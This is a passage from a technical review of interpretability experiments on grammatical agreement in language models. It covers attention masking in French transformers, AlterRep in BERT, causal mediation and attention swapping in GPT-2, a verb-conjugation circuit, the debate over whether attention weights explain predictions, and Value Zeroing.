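| All | 98.9% | 89.1% | 96.7% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| 2 heuristics | 97.7% | 70.1% | 91.5% | 64.2% | 54.9% |
| 1 heuristic | 96.8% | 73.0% | 94.1% | 67.7% | 51.4% |
| 0 heuristics | 94.1% | 67.9% | 89.3% | 63.8% | 51.0% |

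(Some participle scores with nothing hidden are slightly lower than in Li and colleagues' main results, by 2.3 points in the hardest grade. They do not explain the difference.)

Masking the cue noun greatly reduces accuracy in both constructions, but masking *que* does so only for participles. In the one-heuristic grade, masking *que* lowers accuracy by 44.8 points for participles and 2.7 for verbs, and the largest drop it causes for verbs in any grade is 6.2 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the transformers use two distinct mechanisms, both consistent with French grammar, in which the participle agrees with *que* but the verb has no relation to it. They also conclude that the model relies on the same words as people do.

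None of these experiments includes a control that masks an equal number of irrelevant words, so the drops in accuracy might come from hiding any words at all. For *que* and the participle, however, the other words between cue and target are close to such a control. An average participle sentence has about four of them, yet hiding them all lowers accuracy in the one-heuristic grade by only 9.0 points, a fifth of the loss from hiding *que*. The contrast was even larger in Li and colleagues' earlier experiment, which graded sentences by the number of attractors. With two attractors, hiding the other words (except the one before the target) lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 68.3%, while hiding *que* lowered it to 36.4%.

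Some ordinary sentences contain almost no other words to mask. French allows the subject of a relative clause to follow its verb, so only *que* and the auxiliary separate the noun from the participle. Li and colleagues (2021) found 1,599 such sentences, and the transformers were right in 88.0% of them. When the auxiliary and the participle differed in number, they were still right in 80%. The transformers can therefore usually choose the participle without relying on other words in the clause, although their accuracy rises to 95.1% when the distance between the noun and the participle is three or four words.

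### Whether "the noun before *que*" explains the drops

The shortcut "agree with the noun before *que*" could produce the same pattern that Li and colleagues attribute to grammar. A model that used this shortcut would need *que* and the noun, but not the other words in the clause.

The results for the grades with one and two heuristics do not rule out this shortcut, because it is usually one of the heuristics that succeed there. When Li and colleagues added it to their 2021 list, 2,162 participle sentences moved from the hardest grade into the one-heuristic grade, where they make up 75% of the 2,870 sentences. By the same arithmetic, the shortcut gives the right answer in 96% of the sentences in the two-heuristic grade. The fall from 76.9% to 32.1% is therefore weak evidence against the shortcut.

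In the 987 hardest sentences, the noun before *que* always has the wrong number. The transformers' accuracy on these sentences falls from 73.8% to 30.8% when *que* is masked. A model that relied on the shortcut would get every one wrong, and masking *que* could only help it, so the transformers must be using *que* for something else.

The model could still be using a more elaborate shortcut. In *les bureaux en métal qu'il a vus*, a rule such as "go back from *que*, skip any noun that follows a preposition, and agree with the next one" gives the correct plural. This rule would also need both *que* and the cue. However, skipping prepositional phrases is already a simple way of grouping words, and a shortcut becomes more like grammar as it gains such exceptions. The masking experiment rules out the simple shortcut in the hardest grade but cannot rule out every rule that starts from *que*.

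Hiding *que* from the last position before the verb hardly changes the verb results, so that position does not need to read *que* directly. This does not show whether the model uses the shortcut for verbs either, because the mask does not hide *que* from earlier words. One of them could have used *que* to find the noun before it and stored that noun's number for the last position to read.

### How *que* affects the participle

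A transformer could follow the grammatical analysis, passing the plural from *cadeaux* to *que* and then from *que* to *a*. The last position might then not need to attend to *cadeaux*, so masking the noun there should do little harm to the model's predictions.

Hiding the noun greatly reduces participle accuracy, so the transformers probably also read the noun directly. Overall, accuracy falls further without the noun (to 71.4%) than without *que* (to 78.8%), although the two are about equal in the hardest grade. The order was reversed in the earlier experiment, where accuracy with two attractors was 47.0% without the noun and 36.4% without *que*. Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé hid the noun's dependents too, according to the French version of that study, *Les représentations distribuées sont-elles vraiment distribuées* (2022), so a visible *les* cannot explain the reversal. The two experiments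 used differently trained transformers, and how much they rely on the noun relative to *que* may vary with training.

Apart from any number information it carries, *que* may also matter because it signals that the object comes before the participle, which is the condition for agreement with *avoir*. Without that signal, the visible words *le directeur a* could begin an ordinary sentence such as *le directeur a accepté les cadeaux*, where *accepté* correctly has no *-s*. If a model represented the gifts as plural but not as the object, predicting the singular would then be grammatically justified.

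Masking removes both the number and the signal that a relative clause has begun. Activation patching could separate them by replacing what *a* receives from *que* with what it receives from *que* in the singular sentence, *Le cadeau que le directeur a accepté*. This would change the number but keep the signal that a relative clause has begun. If the model still chose *acceptés*, it would not be getting the number from *que*.

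### Accuracy below 50%

With both the cue and *que* hidden, the transformers choose the right participle in only 10.0% of the hardest sentences. A score this far below 50% doesn't show that the attractors caused the errors, because 99% of the target participles in these sentences are plural. A model that lost all information about number and always chose the singular, which is more common overall, would score 1%.

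The singular baseline explains the participle scores surprisingly well, but not the verb scores:

| Sentences | Score if always singular | Transformers with cue and *que* hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Participles, 5 heuristics | 94% | 92.5% |
| Participles, all | 65% | 66.9% |
| Participles, 0 heuristics | 1% | 10.0% |
| Verbs, 5 heuristics | 91% | 95.8% |
| Verbs, all | 70% | 86.0% |
| Verbs, 0 heuristics | 4% | 63.8% |

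A model that switched to surface heuristics would also do badly in the hardest grade, where all five heuristics fail. The two explanations lead to different predictions in the easiest grade. There the auxiliary, usually the most recent word marked for number, always agrees with the participle, so a model that followed it whenever the cue and *que* were hidden would be right nearly every time. The actual score was 92.5%, slightly lower than the model would get by always choosing the singular. Returning to the singular therefore fits the result better than switching to this heuristic, though neither fits exactly, and a mixture is possible.

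Li and colleagues report that masking harms plural targets more than singular ones in both constructions, and that the below-chance scores without *que* come mainly from plurals. They do not give separate masked scores for singulars and plurals. Sentences with a singular cue among plural attractors would be the most useful, because after masking, a model that defaults to the singular would get them right, while one that follows nearby words would get them wrong. The hardest grade contains hardly any sentences of this kind.

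The transformers recover the plural for verbs in most of the hardest sentences, even when they cannot attend directly to the subject or *que*. The number must therefore reach the verb through other words. This indirect route hardly works for participles, although the probes found the plural in those other words too. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues trained the probes on the output of the last layer. Attention heads receive vectors only from earlier layers, so the number could reach a word's vector too late for *a* to use it. Probes on the earlier layers could test this.

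### One sentence in detail

For *Les cadeaux que le directeur a acceptés*, Li and colleagues also give each form's log probability, which shows much more about the mask's effect than accuracy does. The probabilities below assume natural logarithms.

| | *acceptés* (plural) | *accepté* (singular) | Plural minus singular | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | −5.9 | −8.3 | +2.4 | 0.3% |
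| *Que* hidden | −13.7 | −11.9 | −1.8 | 0.0008% |

The logarithms for the six earlier words are identical in both runs, as they should be if the mask acts only when the model predicts the participle.

Before the intervention, the plural is about 11 times as probable as the singular. Afterwards, the singular is 6 times as probable as the plural, so the prediction becomes wrong. The logit difference, which equals the difference between the log probabilities, moves by 4.2 in favour of the singular.

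The mask makes both forms much less likely. The plural's log probability (natural log) falls by 7.8, making it about 2,400 times less probable, and the singular's falls by 3.6, making it about 37 times less probable. Together they are nearly 400 times less probable than before, so the model now assigns almost all the probability to other words. If the mask had removed only the number, the singular should have gained roughly the probability that the plural lost.

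It is not clear why both forms became less likely. If the model had taken *le directeur a* as the start of an ordinary sentence, *accepté* should have remained a plausible next word and probably become more likely, because the participle would then need no agreement. The result suggests that the mask also disrupted the model's expectations about which verb comes next, or put the model in a state that does not occur in normal text. In training, the model can always attend from *a* to every earlier word, so it has never had to make a prediction with a gap in the middle of its input.

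This example shows that a prediction can change from right to wrong because of an intervention that affects much more than grammatical number, but one example cannot show how often this happens in the 68,497 participle sentences. Reporting the combined probability of the two forms alongside the accuracy would show, for each grade, whether the participle was still a likely prediction.

### One mechanism or two

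The inference that there are two mechanisms rests on comparing constructions that differ in more than grammar. For example, the transformers are less reliable on participles than on verbs, especially in the plural. If the margin between the singular and plural forms is usually smaller for participles, the same disturbance would reverse the model's choice for more participles than verbs, even if the model handled both in the same way.

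A general weakness of one construction cannot explain the whole pattern, because hiding *que* hurts participles more, while hiding the other words between cue and target hurts verbs more. In the one-heuristic grade, the losses from hiding those other words are 9.0 points for participles and 45.4 for verbs. Participles therefore depend more on *que* and verbs more on the rest of the clause.

Distance could explain the contrast, however, since the verb is on average about twice as far from its cue as the participle is. In the longer sentences, *que* is only one of many words that may carry the noun's number, so masking it may have less effect. Masking all the other words also removes about ten words for verbs, compared with four for participles. Comparing participles and verbs at equal distances would show how much of the contrast remains, but Li and colleagues do not break down their masking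 results by distance.

Even if the contrast survived, it would show only that the two predictions depend on different words, not that they use different parts of the network. The same heads could retrieve the noun's number in both constructions, while a few additional heads used *que* to determine whether the participle should agree. The mask presumably acts on all 256 heads at once, so it cannot distinguish this arrangement from two fully separate mechanisms. The results are therefore compatible with the claim in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* that agreement relies on shared components.

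### Why hiding the clause harms the verb

Masking the relative clause reduces accuracy on verb agreement more than masking the verb's subject does, a result Li and colleagues did not expect. In *Les chats que Noûr aime bien jouent*, the verb *jouent* agrees with *chats*, and *Noûr aime bien* is grammatically irrelevant to its form. Yet in the one-heuristic grade, accuracy falls to 51.4% without the clause words and to 73.0% without the subject. The gap is much larger than the reported spread among the five transformers, which is about 2 points in each condition.

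In the hardest grade, the transformers score 51.0%, while a model that always chose the singular would be right in only 4% of sentences, so the score doesn't mean that the transformers are guessing. They choose the plural about half the time, which shows that the visible subject still influences them, but direct access to it is not enough for them to choose the correct number reliably.

Li and colleagues suggest that the missing information concerns the relative clause's boundaries. They argue that many words in the sentence carry the subject's number, but the model also has to know that the relative clause has ended before it can apply that number to the main verb. They cite earlier work on English in support, but say the hypothesis needs further experiments.

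In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) altered BERT's vectors directly, instead of intervening on attention, with a method they call AlterRep. BERT reads the whole sentence and fills in a missing word. In *The skater the officers love ___ happy*, the missing verb should be singular to agree with *skater*. If BERT wrongly treated the blank as part of the relative clause, it might make the verb agree with *officers* instead.

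Ravfogel and colleagues wanted to alter only the information about relative clauses in BERT's vectors. To find it, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them, and recorded the direction the classifier used. They then removed that direction and trained another classifier on what was left, repeating this until they had eight directions at right angles to one another. The training data contrasted sentences such as *My cousin that liked the book hated movies* with *My cousin liked the book and hated movies*, so that the same word was inside a relative clause in one but not in the other. All the verbs were in the past tense and had the same form in the singular and plural, so the directions were unlikely to contain information about verb number.

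Write $h$ for the vector at the missing verb, $w$ for each of the eight directions, scaled to length one, and $h_N$ for the part of $h$ that lies along none of them. The two altered vectors are then

$$h^+ = h_N + \alpha \sum_w |w \cdot h|\,w, \qquad h^- = h_N - \alpha \sum_w |w \cdot h|\,w$$

The vector $h^+$ marks the verb as inside the clause, and $h^-$ marks it as outside. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change, and Ravfogel and colleagues used 4. For example, if a vector measures −0.5 along one direction, it measures +2 there in $h^+$ and −2 in $h^-$. $h_N$ stays the same. They inserted the altered vector in one layer at a time and let the later layers run normally.

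The probability of error was the wrong form's share of the combined probability of *is* and *are*. Before the intervention, it was about 8% in sentences where the noun inside the clause differed in number from the subject. Marking the verb as inside the clause raised the error by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect in layer 7 of 12. Marking the verb as outside the clause lowered the error by at most 2 points. This change was uncertain, but the low initial error left little room for improvement. In sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb, marking the verb as outside lowered the error by up to 16 points.

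Several controls support the view that BERT uses clause boundaries to choose the verb. The intervention had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number, or when the sentence had no relative clause. Altering random sets of eight directions in the same way had only small effects, which did not fit the predictions. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, so BERT seems to represent the types in partly the same way. Linear classifiers could detect the clause information in every layer, but altering it had the predicted effect only in the middle layers, about 5 to 8.

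Ravfogel and colleagues obtained similar results with a larger BERT. In the smaller versions, the random changes had more effect, and only some layers showed the expected further rise in error. Neither layer of the smallest, two-layer version showed it. They warn that negative results from the method are hard to interpret, because later layers may use information in ways that linear classifiers miss.

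AlterRep makes the clause-boundary explanation plausible but does not confirm it for French. It shows that a model can use information about boundaries at the position of the verb, but not where that information comes from or that its loss caused the drop in the French experiment. BERT also has access to the words after the missing verb, unlike Li and colleagues' transformers.

There are at least two other explanations. First, the clause words carry the subject's number as well as information about the boundary. If the model normally reads the number from them, hiding them removes most of its copies and leaves only the subject itself and *que*. The model scores 63.8% without direct access to either, which shows that the copies are useful. Second, the mask hides about ten words in an average verb sentence, while the subject and its dependents are often just two. If the remaining weights are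 rescaled, all the attention normally given to those ten words shifts to the few that are left, including the words before the subject. This could disrupt the prediction even if none of the hidden words carried relevant information. A control that hid ten irrelevant words would help test this, although few sentences contain that many outside the clause.

A small change to the mask would test the boundary hypothesis more directly. The original experiment hides the rest of the relative clause but leaves *que* visible. The remaining words, *Les chats que*, signal that a relative clause has begun but not that it has ended. French allows the verb to follow *que* immediately, so the next word could well be a verb that agrees with a later noun. If this is the problem, hiding *que* too should restore some of the accuracy, because a main verb would be expected after *Les chats* alone. If the model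 instead relies on the copies of the subject's number, or if accuracy drops simply because too many words are hidden, hiding one more word should make the results worse.

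## Swapping attention weights in GPT-2

The French mask hides words from every head at once, so the model has to predict with a gap in its input. Swapping attention weights is less disruptive because it can act on a single head and gives that head weights the model produces on a slightly different sentence. Vig and colleagues introduced it to study gender bias in GPT-2, as part of a method known as causal mediation analysis. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied the method to English verbs and their subjects in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*.

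### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis comes from statistics, where it is used to separate the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Vig and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A drug for a disease gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The aspirin is the mediator. The drug's direct effect is what it would do if patients took only the aspirin they would have taken without the drug. Its indirect effect is what would happen if patients did not get the drug but still took the aspirin it would have led them to take.

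In a language model, the change to the sentence corresponds to the drug, and a component such as a neuron or an attention head corresponds to the aspirin. Let $u$ be the original prompt, $u'$ the altered prompt, and $y$ the ratio between the probabilities of two possible continuations. Write $z \leftarrow u'$ when the experimenter sets the component $z$ to the value it has on $u'$. The three effects, averaged over prompts, are

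$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y(u')}{y(u)} - 1\right] \quad \text{(total)}$$

$$\mathrm{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y(u';\, z \leftarrow u)}{y(u)} - 1\right] \quad \text{(natural direct)}$$

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y(u;\, z \leftarrow u')}{y(u)} - 1\right] \quad \text{(natural indirect)}$$

Vig and colleagues calculate the total effect using the prompt *The nurse said that*. GPT-2 gives *he* a probability of 3.1% and *she* 22.4%, so the ratio of *he* to *she* is 0.14. When *man* replaces *nurse*, the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio is 13.1. The total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect of one neuron, the experimenter runs the model on the *nurse* sentence but sets that neuron to the value it had on the *man* sentence.

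The indirect effect is therefore the result of activation patching from the altered sentence into the original, expressed on a different scale. If the patch shifts the logit difference by $s$ towards the numerator of $y$, the indirect effect on that prompt is $e^s - 1$. This scale is asymmetric, since a shift of 1 towards the numerator gives an effect of +1.72 and a shift of 1 away from it gives −0.63. A few prompts with large positive shifts can therefore dominate an average.

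In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. This need not hold in neural networks, which are nonlinear, but Vig and colleagues found that it held approximately for the attention heads they tested.

### Swapping weights for pronouns

To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used the attention weights as the mediator. They took sentences from Winobias, a set of examples for testing gender stereotypes, such as *The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she*. This sentence can continue with *was caring* if *she* is the nurse, or *was screaming* if *she* is the farmer. Vig and colleagues changed *she* to *he*, recorded each head's attention weights from the pronoun, and used those weights for the same head when they ran the model on the original sentence.

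The attention weights affected the models' predictions. In the smallest standard GPT-2, swapping ten of the 144 heads had as much effect as swapping all of them, and the first six heads that the search selected were all in layers 4 and 5 (counting from 0). One of the three most influential heads attended from the pronoun to the stereotypical candidate (the nurse), and another attended to the other candidate. In all but the smallest of five GPT-2 models, the indirect effect through all the heads together was larger than the direct effect.

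The total effect was small, however. Changing the pronoun raised the ratio in this model by an average of 11.5% across all 160 sentences. The average rose to 25% after Vig and colleagues discarded the sentences with negative effects and the quarter of the remaining sentences with the smallest effects.

Attention weights suit this question because choosing between the nurse and the farmer means choosing which word to attend to. The pronoun is also the last word of the prompt, so changing it changes the query at that position and is likely to change the weights there. In subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the subject is the same noun phrase whether it is singular or plural, and changing its number does not directly change the query at the last position unless the subject is the last word of the prompt.

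### Six English constructions

Finlayson and colleagues switched the verb's subject between singular and plural and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They used templates to generate 300 prompts for each of six constructions, combining nouns and verbs at random so that familiar word pairs would not help the model.

| Construction | Prompt | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Subject next to verb | *The athlete* | *confuses* |
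| Inside an object relative clause | *The friend (that) the lawyers* | *like* |
| Across one adverb | *The kids gently* | *admire* |
| Across two adverbs | *The father openly and deliberately* | *avoids* |
| Across a prepositional phrase | *The mother behind the cars* | *approves* |
| Across an object relative clause | *The farmer (that) the parents love* | *confuses* |

Their ratio $y$ divides the probability of the incorrect verb form by that of the correct one. Swapping the subject's number makes the incorrect form correct, so the total effect for a pair of prompts can be written as

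$$\mathrm{TE} = G_{\text{singular}} \times G_{\text{plural}} - 1, \qquad G = \frac{P(\text{correct form})}{P(\text{incorrect form})}$$

A general preference for the singular or the plural cancels out of this product because it raises one $G$ by the same factor by which it lowers the other. Such a preference can distort accuracy, as it did in the French results, where a tendency to choose the singular explained many of the scores.

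When the verb directly followed its subject, the total effect was between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the size of GPT-2. If both factors were equal, the correct form would be about 30 to 70 times as probable as the incorrect one. Adverbs between the subject and verb increased the effect. They raised the probability of both forms, but raised it more for the correct form. Finlayson and colleagues suspect that an adverb signals an upcoming verb. Prepositional phrases and relative clauses reduced the effect. Larger models did not consistently have larger effects, although earlier work had found them more accurate.

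Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium preferred the correct form more strongly for plural subjects than for singular ones in every construction. The French transformers had the opposite bias. One possible reason, which Finlayson and colleagues mention, is that English marks the third-person singular verb with *-s* and leaves the plural bare, so the plural may act as a default.

### Neurons

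Finlayson and colleagues then measured the indirect effect of each neuron and averaged the top 5% in each layer. When the subject stood next to the verb, the effect rose steadily towards the top of GPT-2. When anything separated them, even a single adverb, the effect peaked at layer 0 and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Transformer-XL, another left-to-right model, showed the same two patterns. XLNet, which trains on many different word orders, showed only the second. Including or omitting the word *that* made no clear difference to the patterns. With random weights, GPT-2's effects were close to zero above layer 0.

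Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has two agreement mechanisms, one of which works only when subject and verb are adjacent. There may be a simpler explanation if they changed neurons only at the subject, just as Vig and colleagues changed them only at the profession word, such as *nurse*. The two profiles would then follow from the design of the transformer. In *The athlete*, the model predicts the next word from the top-layer vector of the subject, *athlete*. In *The kids gently*, it predicts from the top-layer vector of *gently*, and no later layer remains to carry a change in the top-layer vector of *kids* to that position. The effect at the top layer would therefore be zero however the model handled agreement. This would also explain the XLNet result, because XLNet predicts each word from a separate position and so never from the subject's.

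### Attention heads

Finlayson and colleagues report attention-head results for the smallest standard GPT-2. They label each head by its layer and number, both counted from 0, so 10-9 is head 9 in layer 10. A positive indirect effect means that giving a head the state it has in the sentence with the other subject pushes the model towards the other verb form. A head that passes on the subject's grammatical number should therefore have a positive effect.

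Finlayson and colleagues found no consistent pattern across constructions. Heads in the upper-middle layers had the largest effects, both positive and negative. Head 10-9 had a negative effect in most constructions that separate subject and verb, but not across a plural relative clause. It had no strong effect when subject and verb were adjacent. Head 11-11 was the most consistently positive, though its effect was usually small. Inside a relative clause with a plural noun before it, most heads had positive effects. In most other constructions, positive and negative effects were about equally common, and their sum over all 144 heads was close to zero, often slightly negative. The researchers say the effects may be noise.

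They therefore tried a second intervention, which leaves the sentence unchanged and sets the head to zero. The results were more consistent. Head 0-10, in the lowest layer, had a strong effect in every construction. It always attended mainly to the second word of the prompt, while head 2-8 focused on the fifth. Finlayson and colleagues infer that the contribution of low-layer attention to agreement may depend largely on the position of important words rather than on sentence structure. The top layers also had positive effects, except in the constructions with adverbs. Their effects sometimes came close to those of the lower layers, but no single head stood out. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the top layers may contain more abstract information about structure, spread over many heads.

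The templates make word position hard to separate from grammatical role. The second word is the subject in five of the six constructions. The exception is agreement inside a relative clause, as in *The friend that the lawyers*, where the second word is an attractor and the subject is the fifth word. A head that always attends to the second word therefore follows the "first noun" heuristic, which is right in nearly all of these prompts. Adding an opening phrase, as in *After lunch the athlete*, would move the subject and show whether the head still attends to it.

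Head 0-10 itself almost certainly relies on position or word identity. It is in the lowest layer, so no earlier layer has combined information from several words, and it receives only the word at each position and the position's number. It can't distinguish a subject from any other noun in the same place. Later layers could still use what it copies in a way that depends on structure, so the head's simple attention pattern is weak evidence about the mechanism as a whole.

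The effects of zeroing a head are probably due at least partly to something other than the transport of number. Zeroing removes everything else the head supplies too, and a change in layer 0 affects all the layers above. In the top layers, the effects are not consistent where agreement most needs attention. In *The athlete*, the subject is already the last word, so its number doesn't have to move. In *The kids gently*, the number has to move from *kids* to *gently*, yet only the adverb constructions lack a consistent effect in the top layers.

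### Why swapped weights may change nothing

Agreement must still depend on attention, despite the near-zero result. In four of the six constructions, other words separate the subject from the verb, so only attention can carry the subject's number to the verb. The total effects in those constructions show that the subject's number strongly influences the verb.

A likely explanation is that the heads attend to the same words whether the subject is singular or plural. The subject's number would then travel in the value vectors, which the swap leaves unchanged. Let $a$ and $v$ be a head's attention weights and value vectors on the original sentence, and $a'$ and $v'$ those on the sentence with the other subject. The difference between the head's two outputs, before the final matrix $W_O$, splits exactly into two parts:

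$$r'_i - r_i = \sum_j (a'_{ij} - a_{ij})\,v_j \;+\; \sum_j a'_{ij}\,(v'_j - v_j)$$

Swapping the weights produces only the first sum, while patching the whole output produces both. If the weights are the same in both sentences, the first sum is zero even when the head carries all the information about number, as in the invented example with *keys* and *cabinet*.

This explanation is an inference, and it assumes that Finlayson and colleagues swapped attention weights. They mention only setting an "attention head" to another value, which could also mean its output. Weights are more likely, because Finlayson and colleagues follow the approach of Vig and colleagues, who swapped weights, and compare their result with an earlier finding that attention weights have no straightforward connection with a model's syntactic behaviour. Their results also fit better with weights. Replacing whole outputs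 should have produced positive effects for at least the heads that bring the subject's number to the last position, unless other heads made up for each change.

Averaging may also hide some heads that respond to number. For example, if a head attends more strongly to plural nouns, the swapped weights increase its attention to a singular subject, which strengthens the correct verb and gives a negative effect. With a plural subject, they reduce that attention, which weakens the correct verb and gives a positive effect. The two effects largely cancel if the average covers both kinds of prompt. Separate results for singular and plural subjects would reveal such a head.

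Swapping one head at a time could also miss a joint effect. For pronouns, Vig and colleagues found that the heads' separate effects added up to within about 11% of the effect of swapping them all together. But for neurons in the same model, the separate effects added up to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Finlayson and colleagues recommend intervening on groups of heads in future work.

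Evidence from BERT supports the idea that the vectors carry the subject's number to the verb. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) altered BERT's vectors and found that its choice of verb form depends on a linear encoding of the subject's number. Changing this encoding has predictable effects on accuracy. The encoding is at the subject's position in the first layer and at the verb's position in the last. In the middle layers it is spread over several positions, especially when several words indicate the number. The study does not identify the heads that move this information, and BERT, unlike GPT-2, reads the whole sentence at once.

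### A set of twelve heads

If the value vectors encode grammatical number, replacing whole head outputs should reveal heads that the weight swap missed. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) replaced outputs in the same small GPT-2 to find a circuit, a small part of a network that can produce a given behaviour without the rest. The simplest prompts are a single name, such as *Alice*, after which the model should prefer *walks* to *walk*. Plural prompts join two names, as in *Alice and Bob*.

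To search for a circuit, Africa first patches each head with its output on a contrasting prompt, for instance one with the other number, and records how much the logit difference changes. Africa then ranks the heads by the size of this change, regardless of direction. Starting from the top, the search adds each head that improves accuracy to the circuit, and stops when the circuit comes close enough to the full model. To test a circuit, Africa replaces the output of every head outside it with that head's output on a randomly chosen prompt, a method called resample ablation.

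For the simplest prompts, the search stopped at twelve heads in seven layers. With only these heads intact, GPT-2 chose the correct form 65% of the time, compared with 70% for the full model. Head 11-7 had the largest individual effect, and the set also included two others from the top layer, 11-4 and 11-6. Africa then added heads for harder settings.

| Setting | Example | Heads in circuit | Circuit accuracy | Full model |
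|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | *Alice walks* | 12 | 65% | 70% |
| Plural | *Alice and Bob walk* | 23 | 53% | 88% |
| Pronoun | *She walks* | 22 | 57% | 88% |
| Irregular verb | *Alice eats* | 97 | 82% | 93% |
| Opening word | *Surprisingly, Alice walks* | 82 | 78% | 91% |
| Past tense | *Alice walked* | 55 | 63% | 86% |
| Negation | *Alice does not walk* | 29 | 53% | 91% |
| All combined | | 125 | 80% | 100% |

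The twelve heads are weak evidence of an agreement mechanism, because the subject of the base prompts is always singular. The correct form always ends in *-s*, so a circuit that favoured *-s* after any subject would do just as well. The plural prompts are the first to test whether the circuit tracks number. On these, the enlarged circuit scores 53%, close to chance, while the full model scores 88%. Africa suggests that plural agreement may be spread more widely, including over the feed-forward layers, which the study leaves out, but warns against drawing conclusions from a circuit that performs badly. The search considers heads one at a time, so it can miss heads that help only in combination.

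Several of the other settings do not test number, because English uses the same verb form for singular and plural subjects in the past tense and after *does not*. The combined setting includes 125 of the 144 heads, so it hardly narrows down where the behaviour comes from.

Africa notes that five heads of the base set, three in layer 11 and two in layer 0, take part in every setting. This follows from the method, since each larger circuit only adds heads to the base set. The reported drastic drop in accuracy without these five heads is better evidence that they matter. An overlap with the earlier study may be more informative. The eleven heads that the search added for plural subjects include 11-11, which had the most consistently positive effect under the weight swap, and 0-10, which stood out under zeroing. With 23 heads in the circuit, though, some overlap could be coincidence.

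To see what the twelve heads do, Africa inspected their attention weights on *Alice walks* and *Alice and Bob walk*, and on the same sentences with the wrong verb form. Heads 0-8 and 1-0 spread their attention over all the earlier words and shifted it only slightly with number. Heads 0-4 and 6-0 attended mainly to the same position or evenly to all positions, whatever the number. Head 1-1 attended to *and*, which only the plural sentences contain. In the upper layers, many heads attended mostly to the first word, *Alice*, regardless of the sentence's structure. Africa concedes that these heads may favour the first position and have nothing to do with agreement. These observations fit the idea that attention weights change little with number, but Africa also describes a group of heads whose attention from the verb to the subject shifts noticeably.

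However, attention from the verb cannot explain why GPT-2 predicts that verb, because the model predicts it at the preceding word. In *Alice and Bob walk*, the relevant weights are those at *Bob*. In *Alice walks*, they are those at *Alice*, where a head has no other word to attend to. The plural sentence also has two extra words, so its weights would differ even if grammatical number had no effect. Comparing the weights at *door* in *the key near the door* and *the keys near the door* would avoid both problems.

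## Zeroing value vectors in BERT

Africa judged the twelve heads partly by where they attend. In 2019, researchers argued over whether attention weights can explain a model's prediction. One response was to measure what the value vectors contribute, which the weights alone do not show.

### The dispute over attention weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the then-common practice of highlighting the words with the highest attention weights as the reasons for a prediction. Most of their models were LSTMs that read a text in both directions and produce a vector for every word. A single attention layer combines these vectors into one, which the model uses to classify the text, for example as a positive or negative film review.

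If attention weights explain a model's prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Jain and Wallace found that neither was consistently true. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's weight and the effect of removing the word was only 0.34, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In one negative review, the weights emphasised *waste*, but Jain and Wallace could construct weights that emphasised *was* instead, and the model still gave the review a score of 0.01, firmly negative. Their best argument is that if the model would have made the same prediction while attending to *was*, we can't conclude that it made the prediction because it attended to *waste*.

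Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the model might never produce those weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the trained parameters that compute them, then searched for new weights separately for each text. For an average film review of 179 tokens, the search could adjust 179 numbers while keeping a single output steady, so its success was unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first false.

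Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. They found such models, but the weights differed less from the original's than the ones Jain and Wallace had constructed. To test whether the new weights were as informative, they imposed them on a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with the new ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. On one of the four datasets, however, the network did just as well with the new weights as with the original ones.

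Much of the disagreement was about what "explanation" means. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter defended attention mainly as a plausible explanation. They agreed that their results should make researchers hesitate to treat it as the only faithful explanation.

Jain and Wallace also tested a model in which each word's vector contains information about that word alone. On film reviews, attention weights correlated more strongly with a measure of how sensitive the output is to each word in this model (0.67) than in the LSTM (about 0.44). In an LSTM, the vector at *was* may already contain information about *waste*, so moving attention from one to the other may change little. The same applies to transformers above the lowest layer, where the cue's number can reach the verb indirectly through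 other words.

In 2026 researchers still disagreed about whether the dispute was settled. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, consider it resolved, with attention weights useful for forming hypotheses but only interventions able to show what drives a prediction. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls the question contested and points out that most of the evidence came from models that classify texts rather than generate them. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), researchers still widely use attention weights to debug and analyse models. Some also run a check, as in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which uses attention to explain its predictions of which laws apply to a court case and tests how those predictions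 change without the most attended sentences.

### How Value Zeroing works

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues developed Value Zeroing in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* to measure how much one word contributes to the vector at another position. To find the contribution of word $j$ to position $i$ in one layer, the method sets the value vector of $j$ to zero in every head of that layer. All queries and keys stay the same, and so do the attention weights. The method then recomputes the layer's output at $i$ and compares its direction with the original. Write $y_i$ for the original output and $y_i^{\neg j}$ for the output without the value of $j$. The score is the cosine distance between them:

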